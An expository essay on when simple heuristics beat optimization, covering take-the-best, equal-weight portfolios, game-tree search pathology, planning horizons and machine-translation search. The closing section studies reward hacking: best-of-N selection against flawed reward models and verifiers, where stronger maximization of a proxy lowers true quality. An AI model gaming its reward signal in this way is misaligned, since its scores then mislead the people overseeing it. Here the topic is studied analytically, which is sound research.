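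Take-the-best is also optimal if the cues are independent once we know which object is larger, and the odds for each cue exceed the product of the odds for all the later cues. Validities of 0.90, 0.75, and 0.67 correspond to odds of 9 to 1, 3 to 1, and about 2 to 1. Since 9 is more than 3 × 2, the choice should follow the football cue even when the university and airport cues both point the other way. If the football cue's validity were 0.80, its odds would be only 4 to 1, and the choice should then follow the other two cues when both point the other way.

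Ignoring information also works better when cues are redundant. In the earlier calculation, an uncorrelated cue with b = 0.2 was worth estimating from 25 cases upward. If that cue has a correlation of 0.9 with one already in the model, the existing cue picks up most of its effect, and the break-even point rises to about 130 cases. Early work by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth gave three rough conditions that favour tallying: even the best linear model explains no more than half of the variation in the outcome, there are at most ten objects per cue, and the cues are correlated.

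A simple rule is not guaranteed to predict better, as Gigerenzer and Brighton demonstrate by comparing take-the-best with a "greedy" version of itself. The ordinary version calculates the validity of each cue once, over all pairs. The greedy version also accounts for how the cues depend on one another. Each time it chooses a cue, it recalculates the validity of the rest given the cues already chosen. It fits known data better, but it has to estimate more from fewer pairs.

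Take-the-best and its greedy version were compared in two artificial environments. In the first, every cue was perfectly valid, but the cues differed in how often they distinguished between two objects. Take-the-best predicted more accurately there. In the second, the cues were uncorrelated and their validity fell off quickly, which is a standard example of conditions that suit take-the-best. The greedy version predicted more accurately there, even though take-the-best had no bias. Variance accounted for almost all of the difference in both environments. So a proof that a rule has no bias in some environment shows that it could work well there, but not that it will beat its rivals on a sample of a given size.

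Take-the-best loses more clearly when many cues matter about equally and point in different directions, because relying on the top cue then ignores too much evidence. It also tends to lose its advantage as data accumulate. A larger sample reduces variance but not bias, so a flexible method eventually outperforms any rule based on wrong assumptions about the environment.

### Stronger competitors and larger samples

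Regression is a fairly weak benchmark, so later researchers compared take-the-best with other methods. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues tested it against a neural network, a decision-tree method and two methods that compare each new case with stored examples. The task was to say which of two German cities was larger. Take-the-best matched or beat all the other methods when the training data covered up to 40% of the cities, but it fell behind when the data covered more.

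Henry Brighton found a flaw in that test. Chater and colleagues had scored the methods on all the cities, including those used for training, which favors methods that memorize. When Brighton scored them only on cities left out of training, take-the-best did better than its rivals at every sample size. He found similar results in most of the 20 data sets from the earlier contest, including comparisons of house prices, the lifespans of mammals and the number of species on Galápagos islands.

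In the city task, the greedy version of take-the-best did no better than the neural network and the decision trees. Since it differs from the ordinary version only in the order of its cues, this is good evidence that estimating how the cues depend on one another hurt performance. But modelling these dependencies doesn't always hurt. The 1999 book also tested Bayesian networks, which can model dependencies between cues, and Collins reports that they beat take-the-best by three points on new data. They need far more computation, and take-the-best compared most favourably with them when there were few examples.

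Woike, Hoffrage and Hertwig (2012) ran a larger test in *Estimating Quantities*, using 99 data sets with an average of 292 cases. The methods estimated an amount instead of comparing two objects. Their most successful heuristic, Zig-QEst, identifies extreme cases first. It might check a cue whose absence signals a very small value, then one whose presence signals a very large value, and so on. It stops at the first such signal and returns the average value of the known cases with the same answer on that cue.

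Zig-QEst and a neural network predicted best, and about equally well, when the methods learned from half of each data set, but regression predicted best when they learned from three quarters. The neural network's lead over Zig-QEst tended to be larger in data sets with more cases (a correlation of 0.32) and smaller in those with more cues (−0.24). We would expect this pattern if variance were the main problem, although the correlations are modest. QEst, a closely related heuristic that separates out only the small values, predicted badly.

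These tests still favoured the simple rules. The researchers again reduced continuous cues to yes or no, and they used fixed settings for the neural network and the decision trees instead of tuning them to each data set. A statistician who wanted the best predictions would have done neither. The tests therefore show that simple rules can match standard methods on small, coarse data, but they give little evidence of how well a tuned method could predict with all the information.

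Simple rules can also do well in business, where firms have plenty of records. Experienced retail managers often treat a customer as lost if she has bought nothing for nine months. When Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim tested this rule in 2008, it identified inactive customers more accurately than a statistical model of purchasing that used more information. Even with plenty of data, a model can do poorly if it is wrong about how customers behave.

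### Equal-weight portfolios

Investing is a harder test for anyone who estimates many quantities. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to find the portfolio with the best balance of average return and risk. For N assets, an investor has to estimate N average returns, N variances and N(N − 1)/2 covariances, which describe how the assets move together. That is 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The 1/N rule divides the money equally among the assets and requires no estimates.

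Suppose two funds each have a volatility of 20% a year and a true average return 5 percentage points a year above that of a savings account, and their returns have a correlation of 0.9. An investor who knew this would split her money equally. For these funds, Markowitz's formula makes the weights proportional to μ₁ − 0.9μ₂ and μ₂ − 0.9μ₁, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the funds' average returns above the savings rate. If she overestimates the first fund's return by half a percentage point, the formula puts 95% of her money into it.

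Errors of half a point are small for financial data. Even after ten years of observation, the difference between the two funds' average returns has a standard error of 2.8 points. If she overestimates the first fund's return by that much, she will put 258% of her money into it and raise the extra 158% by selling the second fund short (selling borrowed shares that she must later return). Her Sharpe ratio (the average return above the savings rate, divided by its standard deviation) will be 28% lower than with equal weights. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, and the formula makes it worse by turning small differences into large bets.

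Equal weights also lower the Sharpe ratio if the funds really differ. If their true expected returns were 6% and 5%, an equal split would have a Sharpe ratio 7% below the best possible. Ignoring a real one-point difference therefore lowers the ratio much less than a typical error in estimating that difference does. An investor would need 320 years of data to reduce the standard error of the estimated difference to half a point.

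*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared equal weights with 14 optimizing models on seven sets of real market data, using past returns to estimate all of the models' inputs before each new investment. No model was consistently better than equal weights on the Sharpe ratio, on turnover (how much the investor has to trade), or on the certainty equivalent (the riskless return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio). In simulations based on the US stock market, plain mean-variance optimization and its extensions needed about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

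Several of the 14 models included corrections for estimation error, so the result also covers investors who adjust for that error. But finding that the models were not consistently better than equal weights doesn't show that they were worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that equal weights ranked first of the 15 strategies on the certainty equivalent but only fifth on the Sharpe ratio.

People who tell this story often add that Markowitz split his own retirement savings equally between stocks and bonds. That is weak evidence for the rule, because he said he did it to avoid regret, not because he expected better returns.

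### Was the contest fair to the optimizers?

Kirby and Ostdiek (2012) argue in *It's All in the Timing* that mean-variance optimization did poorly against equal weights in earlier research largely because of the research design, which concentrated on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. In their own tests, mean-variance optimization often beat equal weights, although trading costs could erase the gain. They also designed two strategies that trade much less, one based on changes in volatility and the other on changes in reward relative to risk. They report that both beat equal weights. This suggests that an optimizer can beat equal weights if its designer limits how strongly it reacts to noisy estimates.

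Mark Kritzman and colleagues made a different objection in 2010, as Collins recounts in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*. DeMiguel and colleagues estimated future returns from the previous 60 or 120 months, which can produce forecasts that no investor would believe. In February 2009, for example, the previous five years of returns implied that American stocks would lose 5.66% a year while bonds earned about 3%. Kritzman and colleagues found that optimized portfolios beat the 1/N portfolio when the forecasts came from longer histories, or just from plausible guesses.

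This is a good objection to the test, since Markowitz never meant investors to project the last few years into the future. But it also changes the comparison, because an investor who replaces noisy estimates with plausible guesses is using knowledge from outside the data, much as a calibrated maximizer does with a prior. Her success depends on how good the guesses are. On the other side, Po-Hsuan Hsu and colleagues argue that most reported wins over equal weights disappear after correcting for data snooping, in which researchers try many strategies on the same history and publish the ones that worked. Collins concludes that he should stop using the 500-year figure, but that nobody has clearly shown the complex methods to be better.

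Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original study on six data sets with returns up to 2023. Again, no strategy beat equal weights everywhere. But with ten years of data for each estimate, the original strategies beat equal weights by a statistically significant margin in 19 cases on the Sharpe ratio, up from 5 in the earlier study, and in 12 cases on the certainty equivalent, up from 2. Each measure had 72 comparisons, and Gelmini and Uberti counted results at the 10% level, so luck alone could account for about seven wins on each. They think the increase probably reflects more volatile markets, which DeMiguel and colleagues had expected to help the optimizers.

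Results for any one strategy varied widely across data sets. On a data set of 24 assets, plain mean-variance optimization had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for equal weights. On a set of industry portfolios, its ratio was only 0.06, compared with 0.22 for equal weights, and its turnover was 154 times the value of the portfolio, compared with 2% for equal weights.

Gelmini and Uberti also let the optimizers use all past data instead of only the last ten years, so the history grew to about 41 years. Plain mean-variance then had 1.8 to 2.5 times the Sharpe ratio of equal weights on three of the six data sets, including those with 21 and 24 assets. It beat equal weights there with fewer than 500 months of data, so the 3,000-month figure can't be a general minimum. On the 24-asset set, however, its certainty equivalent was lower than that of equal weights.

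All three data sets come from the library of the economist Kenneth French. Valeriy Zakamulin has argued, in a paper that Collins describes, that low-volatility stocks in these data tend to have earned unusually high returns, an anomaly that optimizers can exploit. Collins isn't convinced that this counts against the optimizers, since they are meant to find such patterns. But an investor who expects them to keep outperforming has to expect the pattern to last.

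### When are equal weights optimal?

Two papers from 2026 work out when equal weights work well. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal weights give the lowest portfolio variance exactly when every row of the covariance matrix Σ adds up to the same number. Σ lists each asset's variance and its covariance with every other asset. In linear algebra terms, the condition is that a vector of ones is an eigenvector of Σ. Each asset then contributes the same amount to the risk of an equally weighted portfolio, so the investor can't reduce the risk by moving money from one asset to another.

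The assets don't have to be equally risky. Suppose three assets have the covariance matrix

| | Asset 1 | Asset 2 | Asset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Asset 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Asset 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Asset 1 has a higher variance than the other assets but lower covariances with them. Each row of the covariance matrix adds up to 6, so an equal split has the lowest variance.

Feng and colleagues applied this to combining forecasts, where the same mathematics tells a forecaster how much weight to give each model. They used 13 economic indicators to predict American stock returns. Their method mixes equal and optimized weights:

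weights = λ × equal weights + (1 − λ) × optimized weights

They estimated the optimized weights from one period and chose λ by how well the mixture forecast returns in the next. For forecasts one month ahead, the mixture's squared error was up to 5.4% lower than that of the historical average return, while equal weights and optimized weights each did worse than that average on their own. In the best-performing setup, λ was above 0.9 about two thirds of the time, so the method stayed close to equal weights. For forecasts one or two years ahead, versions of the optimized weights did best.

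The gain at one month shows that a small, well-chosen departure from equal weights can be worth estimating. But the gain is not very robust, because the mixture often did badly at six months and its overall advantage shrank when Feng and colleagues extended the data to the end of 2024.

An investor also cares about returns. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, proves that equal weights have the highest possible Sharpe ratio only if each asset's expected return above the savings rate is proportional to its covariance with the equal-weight portfolio. An asset that adds twice as much risk must have twice the expected return above the savings rate. This condition will almost never hold exactly, and an investor who spreads her beliefs smoothly over all possible returns should give it a probability of zero.

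But small departures from the ideal pattern do little harm. Noguer i Alonso shows that if expected returns depart from it by a small amount ε, the loss in the squared Sharpe ratio is proportional to ε². In the example of the two funds, with expected returns of 6% and 5%, the equal split's Sharpe ratio was 7% below the best. If the difference is half as large, 5.75% against 5.25%, the shortfall is only 2%. This also explains why optimizers are unstable. When many different portfolios are nearly equally good, a small error in the estimates can make a very different one look best.

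How close the two funds' expected returns must be for equal weights to work well depends on the correlation between the funds. If the correlation were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the one-point difference in expected returns would leave the equal split's Sharpe ratio more than a third below the best possible. An investor who knew the expected returns precisely could buy the fund with the higher one and sell the other short at very little risk.

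An earlier proof arrives at equal weights by maximizing against the worst case. In Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, an investor has a best guess about the distribution of returns but wants protection if it is wrong. She considers every distribution within a distance κ of her guess and chooses the portfolio whose risk is lowest in the worst of these cases. For a broad class of risk measures, that worst-case risk is

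risk under her best guess + C × κ × size of the weights

Here C is a constant, and in the simplest version the size of the weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. With two funds, the size is 0.71 for an equal split, 0.95 for a split of 95% and 5%, and 3.0 for 258% in one fund and −158% in the other. When κ is small, her choice depends mostly on her best guess. As κ grows, the last term matters more. Equal weights have the smallest size of any weights that add up to 100%, so her best portfolio moves toward 1/N.

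Pflug and colleagues' proof depends on their use of the Wasserstein distance between distributions, which is roughly how far one would have to shift the possible returns to turn one distribution into the other. It treats a shift in any asset's returns alike, so the investor is in effect equally unsure about all of them. That would be a strange assumption if one of the assets were a savings account with a fixed interest rate. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, point out that investors can often estimate the distribution of each individual asset's returns quite accurately. The limiting case doesn't apply to investors who can do this. Pflug and colleagues say that they don't recommend equal weights as a general strategy.

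An investor who uses equal weights still has to decide what to count as an asset. With two bond funds and three stock funds, 1/N puts 60% into stocks if she counts funds, but 50% if she counts stocks and bonds as two classes. In Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler's experiments on retirement plans, many people divided their money equally among the funds offered, so those offered more stock funds put more of their savings into stocks.

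## Can planning further ahead make decisions worse?

The decisions so far stood alone, but the value of a chess move or a robot's step depends on what follows it, so a planner has to look ahead through a series of choices. If she assumes she will take the best-looking option each time, she takes a maximum over noisy estimates at every step. The optimizer's curse can then distort the comparison several times before she makes her first move.

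Two-player games are the oldest example. In principle, a computer could play chess perfectly by minimax search, which works backwards from the final positions. Each position gets the highest value among the positions one move later if it is the computer's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. Chess has far too many positions for this, so programs look ahead a fixed number of moves and estimate the resulting positions with an evaluation function (a formula that might, for example, count the pieces). They then work backwards from these estimates as if they were exact, which makes them plug-in maximizers on their own turns.

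### How a search can amplify errors

Suppose every position is either a win or a loss for the computer, and the evaluation function mistakes one for the other 10% of the time, independently for each position. The computer is to move and has two moves. Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, work out how often a one-move search misjudges the position:

- If both moves win, the search is wrong only when the evaluation function misjudges both, which happens 1% of the time.
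- If one move wins, the search is wrong when the function misjudges that move and gets the losing one right, 9% of the time.
- If both moves lose, the search is wrong when at least one of them looks like a win, 19% of the time.

Evaluating the position without searching would be wrong 10% of the time, so searching does harm only when both moves lose. This is the optimizer's curse again, with equally bad options. Every interesting game has such positions, because a player who always had a winning move could never lose.

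The same happens on the opponent's turns, with wins and losses swapped. Suppose the computer can play B or C. After B, both of the opponent's replies leave the computer winning, so B is a win. After C, one reply leaves it winning and the other losing, so C is a loss.

| Move | True value | Error if evaluated directly | Error after searching the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | win | 10% | 19% |
| C | loss | 10% | 9% |

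If the computer evaluates B and C directly, and tosses a coin when they look equal, it picks the right move 90% of the time. If it looks one move further, that falls to 86%.

Searching one level deeper could reverse this. If the computer has two winning moves after each of the opponent's replies to B, the extra level cuts the error for B to about 2%. So whether deeper search makes decisions worse depends on how the different kinds of position are arranged in the game.

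### The board-splitting game

In *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), the computer scientist Dana Nau described an infinite class of games in which searching deeper makes decisions more and more random. Donald Beal discovered the effect independently. Nau's first examples were abstract trees with assumed errors, but in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), Nau found the same pathology in a game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose.

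Pearl's game starts with a board whose squares each contain a 1 or a 0 at random. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half. The second player cuts what is left in half horizontally and discards one half, and they keep alternating until one square remains. If it contains a 1, whoever moved last wins. The obvious evaluation function counts the 1s that are left.

Nau calculated how often minimax picks the right move when one of the two moves wins and the other loses. He also designed a version in which nearby squares are related. Each move in the game tree carries a random +1 or −1, and the content of a square depends on the sum along the path that leads to it. Squares that share most of their path therefore tend to have the same content. These are the shares of correct decisions with 13 moves left, as Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an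 Alternative to Minimaxing*, gives them:

| Moves searched | Random squares | Related squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.6% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 60.0% | 93.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% | 94.7% |
| 7 | 58.1% | 96.5% |
| 9 | 57.0% | 98.1% |
| 11 | 52.1% | 98.6% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% |

When the squares are random, an eleven-move search does little better than a coin toss, although searching one move further would make it perfect. Counting the 1s becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks, but not fast enough to avoid pathology. Pearl showed that avoiding it in one class of games requires the error to fall by more than half with each extra level.

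Deeper search does more harm when players have more moves to choose from. When players cut the board into five pieces instead of two, with seven moves left, accuracy falls from 59.4% with a one-move search to 53.8% with a five-move search. Nau also proved that under certain conditions, if there are enough moves at each turn, deeper search makes it increasingly likely that every move gets the same top score, so the program has to choose at random.

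### Why chess largely escapes

Chess programs play better when they search deeper. One reason is that a single move usually changes the position only a little, so neighbouring positions have similar values, as in Nau's second game. Another reason, suggested by Pearl, is that some moves end the game abruptly, so even a shallow search reaches some positions that the program can score exactly.

Luštrek, in *Pathology in heuristic search*, gives an explanation that doesn't depend on positions being related. If values are graded rather than just wins and losses, a balanced position is easy to misjudge. Positions further down the tree are often clearly won or lost, so an error of the same size rarely makes a win look like a loss or a loss look like a win. Taking the maximum can also cancel errors, because if the estimate for the best move is much too low, the estimate for another good move can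 take its place.

The higher of two estimates for equally good positions is too high on average (the optimizer's curse), but its standard deviation is 17% smaller than a single estimate's. Overrating all the moves by the same amount doesn't change their order. Sadikov and colleagues found this pattern in king-and-rook against king endgames, where deeper search could make evaluations less accurate but decisions better.

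Even so, pathology still occurs in real games. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) examines how it depends on the number of moves, the similarity of neighbouring positions and how many distinct values the evaluation function can give. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) reports that, in that study, 5.5–9.2% of positions in chess endgames were pathological, although deeper search helped overall. The figure was 19.7% for the 8-puzzle, a one-player sliding-tile puzzle. Kalah, an African game of sowing seeds into pits, was the first real game to show pathology throughout, provided there were enough moves to choose from.

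### Searching with the errors in mind

Pearl proposed replacing minimax with a product rule, which treats evaluations as probabilities of winning. Suppose the computer has two moves, which win with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. Minimax values the position at 0.6. The product rule values it at 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is the probability that at least one move wins if the two chances are independent.

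In Nau's simulations with random squares and 13 moves left, the product rule's accuracy rose from 62.0% with a one-move search to 67.7% with an eleven-move search. But the rule gave players little advantage in games against minimax. They won between 48% and 55% of the 3,200 ten-move games played at each search depth. The two methods are about equally accurate for most of a game, and a player benefits from a good move only by following it with other good moves.

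Wilson and colleagues introduced error-minimizing minimax, which stores the probability of error along with each value. The program discards a search when evaluating the position directly is more reliable. In the example with moves B and C, it would evaluate B directly and search the replies to C. It would then pick the right move 90.5% of the time, slightly more often than either a one-move or a two-move minimax search.

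Zuckerman and colleagues tested error-minimizing minimax on 5,000 board-splitting games, using an evaluation function that was wrong 20% of the time. When both methods searched seven moves ahead, it made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax. It also won more games of a simplified Kalah at every depth they tried. But giving both methods the same search depth favours error-minimizing minimax. Minimax can skip branches that cannot affect the result (alpha-beta pruning), while error-minimizing minimax has to visit them to calculate the errors, so minimax could search deeper in the same computing time. Error-minimizing minimax also assumes that errors are independent, but a function that misjudges one position is likely to misjudge those that follow.

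Both repairs still choose the move with the highest score. They improve on minimax by accounting for how reliable the scores are, so they are closer to a calibrated maximizer than to a heuristic.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Many newer game programs, including the Go program AlphaGo, use Monte Carlo tree search instead of minimax. These programs repeatedly walk down the tree, favouring moves with high average scores but giving a bonus to those they have rarely tried. At the end of each walk, they evaluate one new position and update the averages along the path.

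Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether Monte-Carlo tree search can also get worse with more search. They generated artificial games with an adjustable critical rate, the probability that a move other than the designated best one gives up a won position. At a rate of 1, where only one move kept the win, more search led to worse decisions whatever the other settings. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves and the program explored widely, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

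They also proved that the problem can arise even when every evaluation is perfect. With a critical rate of 1 and two moves per position, the share of winning positions deep in the tree approaches two thirds at one level and one third at the next, whether the first move was right or wrong. If the program explores evenly, the average scores of the two moves therefore converge. Averaging causes the problem here, so a better evaluation function would not help. The proof requires an extreme exploration bonus, above 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions, but in the experiments the pathology appeared at much lower values.

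In 40–50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, the critical rate was above 0.9. They did not show that real chess programs play worse when they search deeper, and left that for later work. But they found that minimax got worse with depth in games with a critical rate of 0.5, only two moves per position and finely graded evaluations. This conflicts with the 2010 account, so the explanation of why deeper search works in chess is probably incomplete.

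### Planning with a learned model

A chess program has the exact rules, and its only errors are in its evaluations. A robot usually has to learn a model of how its actions affect the world, and errors in that model can build up over a long plan.

Planners often give less weight to later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The planning horizon is roughly H = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. An agent can plan with a lower γ than the γₑ by which we judge its results. In 2015 Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on how much it then loses compared with the best possible behaviour. With rewards between 0 and 1, and in the form that Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give it, the limit is

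loss ≤ (γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + 2ε / (1 − γ)², where ε = √(ln(2SA|Π|/δ) / 2n)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is how many times the agent has observed each action in each state. |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at that γ under some model, and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) calls the first term bias and the second variance, like the two parts of prediction error in the previous section.

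Written in terms of horizons, the formula's first term is Hₑ − H, the number of steps the agent ignores, and its second is 2εH². Looking further ahead reduces the first and increases the second. If we treat ε as fixed, the sum is smallest when H = 1/(4ε), which is 25 steps for ε = 0.01. Because ε is proportional to 1/√n, quadrupling the data doubles the best horizon. However, |Π| also grows with the horizon, from 1 to at most the number of possible policies, which favours somewhat shorter plans.

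The bound is pessimistic, but its pattern holds in experiments. Arumugam and colleagues repeated a test by Jiang and colleagues in random environments with ten states and two actions, using models learned from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs. Intermediate discount factors gave the smallest loss, and the best discount factor rose with the amount of data. With 50 runs, an agent has seen each action in each state about 25 times on average. Minimizing the bound would then mean planning hardly beyond the next reward, but planning much further ahead gave the smallest loss in the experiments.

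Arumugam and colleagues call this problem planner overfitting: the planner optimizes its behaviour to exploit errors in the model. For example, if a robot has crossed an icy path once without slipping, its model might rate the path as safe, and a long plan could depend entirely on that path. One remedy is a shorter horizon. Another is to plan as if the agent will act at random a fixed share of the time, which makes it harder to tailor a plan to the model's mistakes. The best share of random actions fell as the amount of data increased. They report that restricting the complexity of the policies also helped.

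*HaM-World* (2026) measures the effect of planning further ahead with neural networks. Its planner tries out sequences of actions in a learned model, adds an estimate of what comes after the last step, carries out the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again. The researchers trained it with a horizon of 6 steps, then varied the horizon without retraining. They used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a cheetah-like robot run, spinning an object with a finger, and reaching a target with an arm.

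| Task | Best horizon | Change in score at 20 steps, compared with 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 12 | +4.8% |
| Running | 14 | −8.8% |
| Finger | 6 | −85.8% |
| Reaching | 6 | −16.3% |

Model error may not be the whole explanation. The planner tried the same number of action sequences at every horizon, and a good sequence of 20 actions is harder to find than one of 6. The model's 20-step predictions were most accurate for the pole, the only task where the longest horizon beat 6 steps. But they were least accurate for reaching, while performance fell by far the most on the finger task.

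### When exact search returned an empty sentence

In an older case, from machine translation, a better search through the same model gave worse results. A neural translation system calculates the probability of each possible translation word by word. There are too many translations to check them all, so systems used beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step. This shortcut seemed a likely cause of many of the mistakes.

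*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) tested the assumption on a standard English–German test set, using an exact search that always finds the most probable translation. Beam search missed that translation for most sentences, even when it kept 100 candidates. But for more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty.

They traced this to a bias towards short translations. A translation's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so each added word lowers it. If each of 20 words has a probability of 0.8, the whole sentence has a probability of 1.2%. If the model gives a 2% chance to stopping before the first word, the empty translation is more probable than the full sentence. A search that takes the most probable word at each step would never find the empty translation, because stopping is not the most probable first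 step.

The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows the same problem developing gradually. For one English–German system, quality peaked when beam search kept 10 candidates. With more candidates, the translations became too short. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) used exact search to find the ten most probable translations. In one example, the empty translation ranked first and the best of the ten ranked last. Most of the ten started much like the human translation, so the model could produce good wording but assigned it the wrong probability.

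Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these systems needed just the right amount of search error, which they found highly unsatisfactory. Beam search was a compromise to save computing time, and nobody had designed it to correct the model's bias toward short sentences.

### Do better models remove the case for shallow planning?

When errors come from limited data, a better model weakens the case for a short horizon. Prior knowledge can have the same effect as more data. Khetarpal and colleagues considered an agent that faces a series of similar tasks and uses shrinkage, mixing its observations of the current task with the average of the earlier ones. After many tasks, the weight on that average is about 1/(1 + σ²m), where σ measures how much the tasks differ and m is the number of observations. If σ is 0.1, the average gets 95% of the weight after 5 observations and 17% after 500. In a small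 test, giving more weight to the true average lengthened the best horizon and reduced the loss, with no new observations from the current task.

But which of two models is more accurate can depend on how far ahead they predict. *HaM-World* compares its model with the one used by an earlier planner, TD-MPC2. Both models ranked the same 64 candidate plans in each of 600 situations. The HaM-World model put the truly best plan first 33% of the time, against 15% for TD-MPC2. On all four tasks, it also predicted more accurately three and five steps ahead, but less accurately 20 steps ahead. Its better short-range accuracy is therefore no reason for an agent that adopts it to plan further ahead.

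A better model therefore justifies planning further ahead only if it is more accurate about the situations that the deeper search reaches. More data of the same kind may not improve that accuracy when the error is systematic, like the translation systems' bias towards short sentences. A weak search can then do well because it never reaches the options whose scores are most inflated, so a stronger search needs more accurate scores.

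## What happens when an imperfect proxy is maximized harder?

The probability that a translation system assigns to a sentence is a proxy for the sentence's quality. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what matters, as schools do with exam marks and universities with citations. People often improve things by optimizing proxies, so Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too strong if taken literally. How well a proxy works depends on its errors and on how hard someone optimizes it.

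Language models make it easy to vary how hard a proxy is maximized. The proxy here is the score from a reward model, which has learned to predict how highly people would rate an answer, usually from examples in which people compared two answers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same question and a program keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as using the reward model to rerank answers, with no extra training. Since neither model changes, changing N changes only the strength of maximization. At N = 1 there is no selection, and at N = 1,000 the program is a plug-in maximizer with 1,000 options.

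### Experiments with a growing N

In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small language model answered each grade-school maths problem up to 512 times, and a reward model selected the answer it scored highest. As the number of answers grew, accuracy rose to a peak of 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. It fell from a peak of 11.5% to 8.5% on harder maths problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The reward model tended to give higher scores to long, detailed answers whether or not they were correct. Larger models now solve nearly all grade-school problems, so these percentages don't show how current products perform, but the declines can be attributed to the number of answers because nothing else changed along each curve.

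*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-N selection on simulated robot arms. A model proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier simulates the next five steps of each and scores them for progress and safety, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence. The researchers added errors to the verifier's simulation, such as misplacing objects by about 10 cm or making the arm respond too strongly. They could then rescore each chosen action without the errors.

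In a task with a soda can, the robot succeeded in five of ten runs at N = 5 but in only one of ten at N = 75. In a task with a frying pan, the predicted score of the chosen actions rose by about two thirds between N = 5 and N = 75, while their error-free score fell from just above zero to just below it. The robot almost never finished the frying pan task, but it finished every time with an error-free verifier.

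Khattar and colleagues chose these tasks because they showed the effect strongly. Across all 60 tasks, raising N from 1 to 75 increased the share of runs completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an error-free verifier. The share of runs with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% for an error-free verifier. On average, verifier errors eliminated about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations, but harder maximization still helped a little.

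Rejecting every action the verifier predicted to be unsafe and taking the best of the rest did not remove the problem. In the same set of situations, this rule let through 95 unsafe actions when it chose among 5 candidates and 161 when it chose among 75. The veto relies on the same faulty predictions as the score, and a larger pool contains more dangerous actions that look safe.

Khattar and colleagues trace the basic pattern to 2021 work by Karl Cobbe and others, who used a learned verifier to select maths solutions, and to a 2023 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. In the 2023 study, raising N actually improved the chosen answers at first, but later made them worse.

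### Why the tail of the error matters

With the bell curves of the earlier sections, true value would not drop as N grows. Suppose true value and error are independent and normal, each with a spread of 1. The chosen answer's true value then averages 1.09 at N = 10, 1.77 at N = 100 and 2.29 at N = 1,000. Its score averages twice as much, so the user's disappointment grows even as the answers improve.

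Other kinds of error behave differently, as a simpler case shows. Suppose half of all answers are good and worth 1, the other half are bad and worth 0, and the score is this value plus an independent error. For a score of at least t, a good answer needs an error of at least t − 1 and a bad one needs an error of at least t. If F(x) is the chance that the error is at least x, then

share of good answers among those scoring at least t = F(t − 1) / (F(t − 1) + F(t))

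The result depends on how much rarer an error of t is than an error of t − 1. The table compares a normal error with a spread of 1, an exponential error with F(x) = e⁻ˣ, and a power-law error with F(x) = 1/x² for x above 1.

| Minimum score t | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 61% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 50.5% |

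With normally distributed errors, very large errors are so rare that a good answer's one-point advantage becomes decisive. With power-law errors, an error of 100 is almost as common as one of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of whether the answer is good. In that case, selection helps at first, but the share of good answers then falls back toward the 50% expected from random choice.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this in general. Let V be the true value, X the error and V + X the proxy. Their theorem has these conditions:

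- V and X are independent, and V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, which means that for very large x, the sum of two independent errors is twice as likely to exceed x as a single error is.
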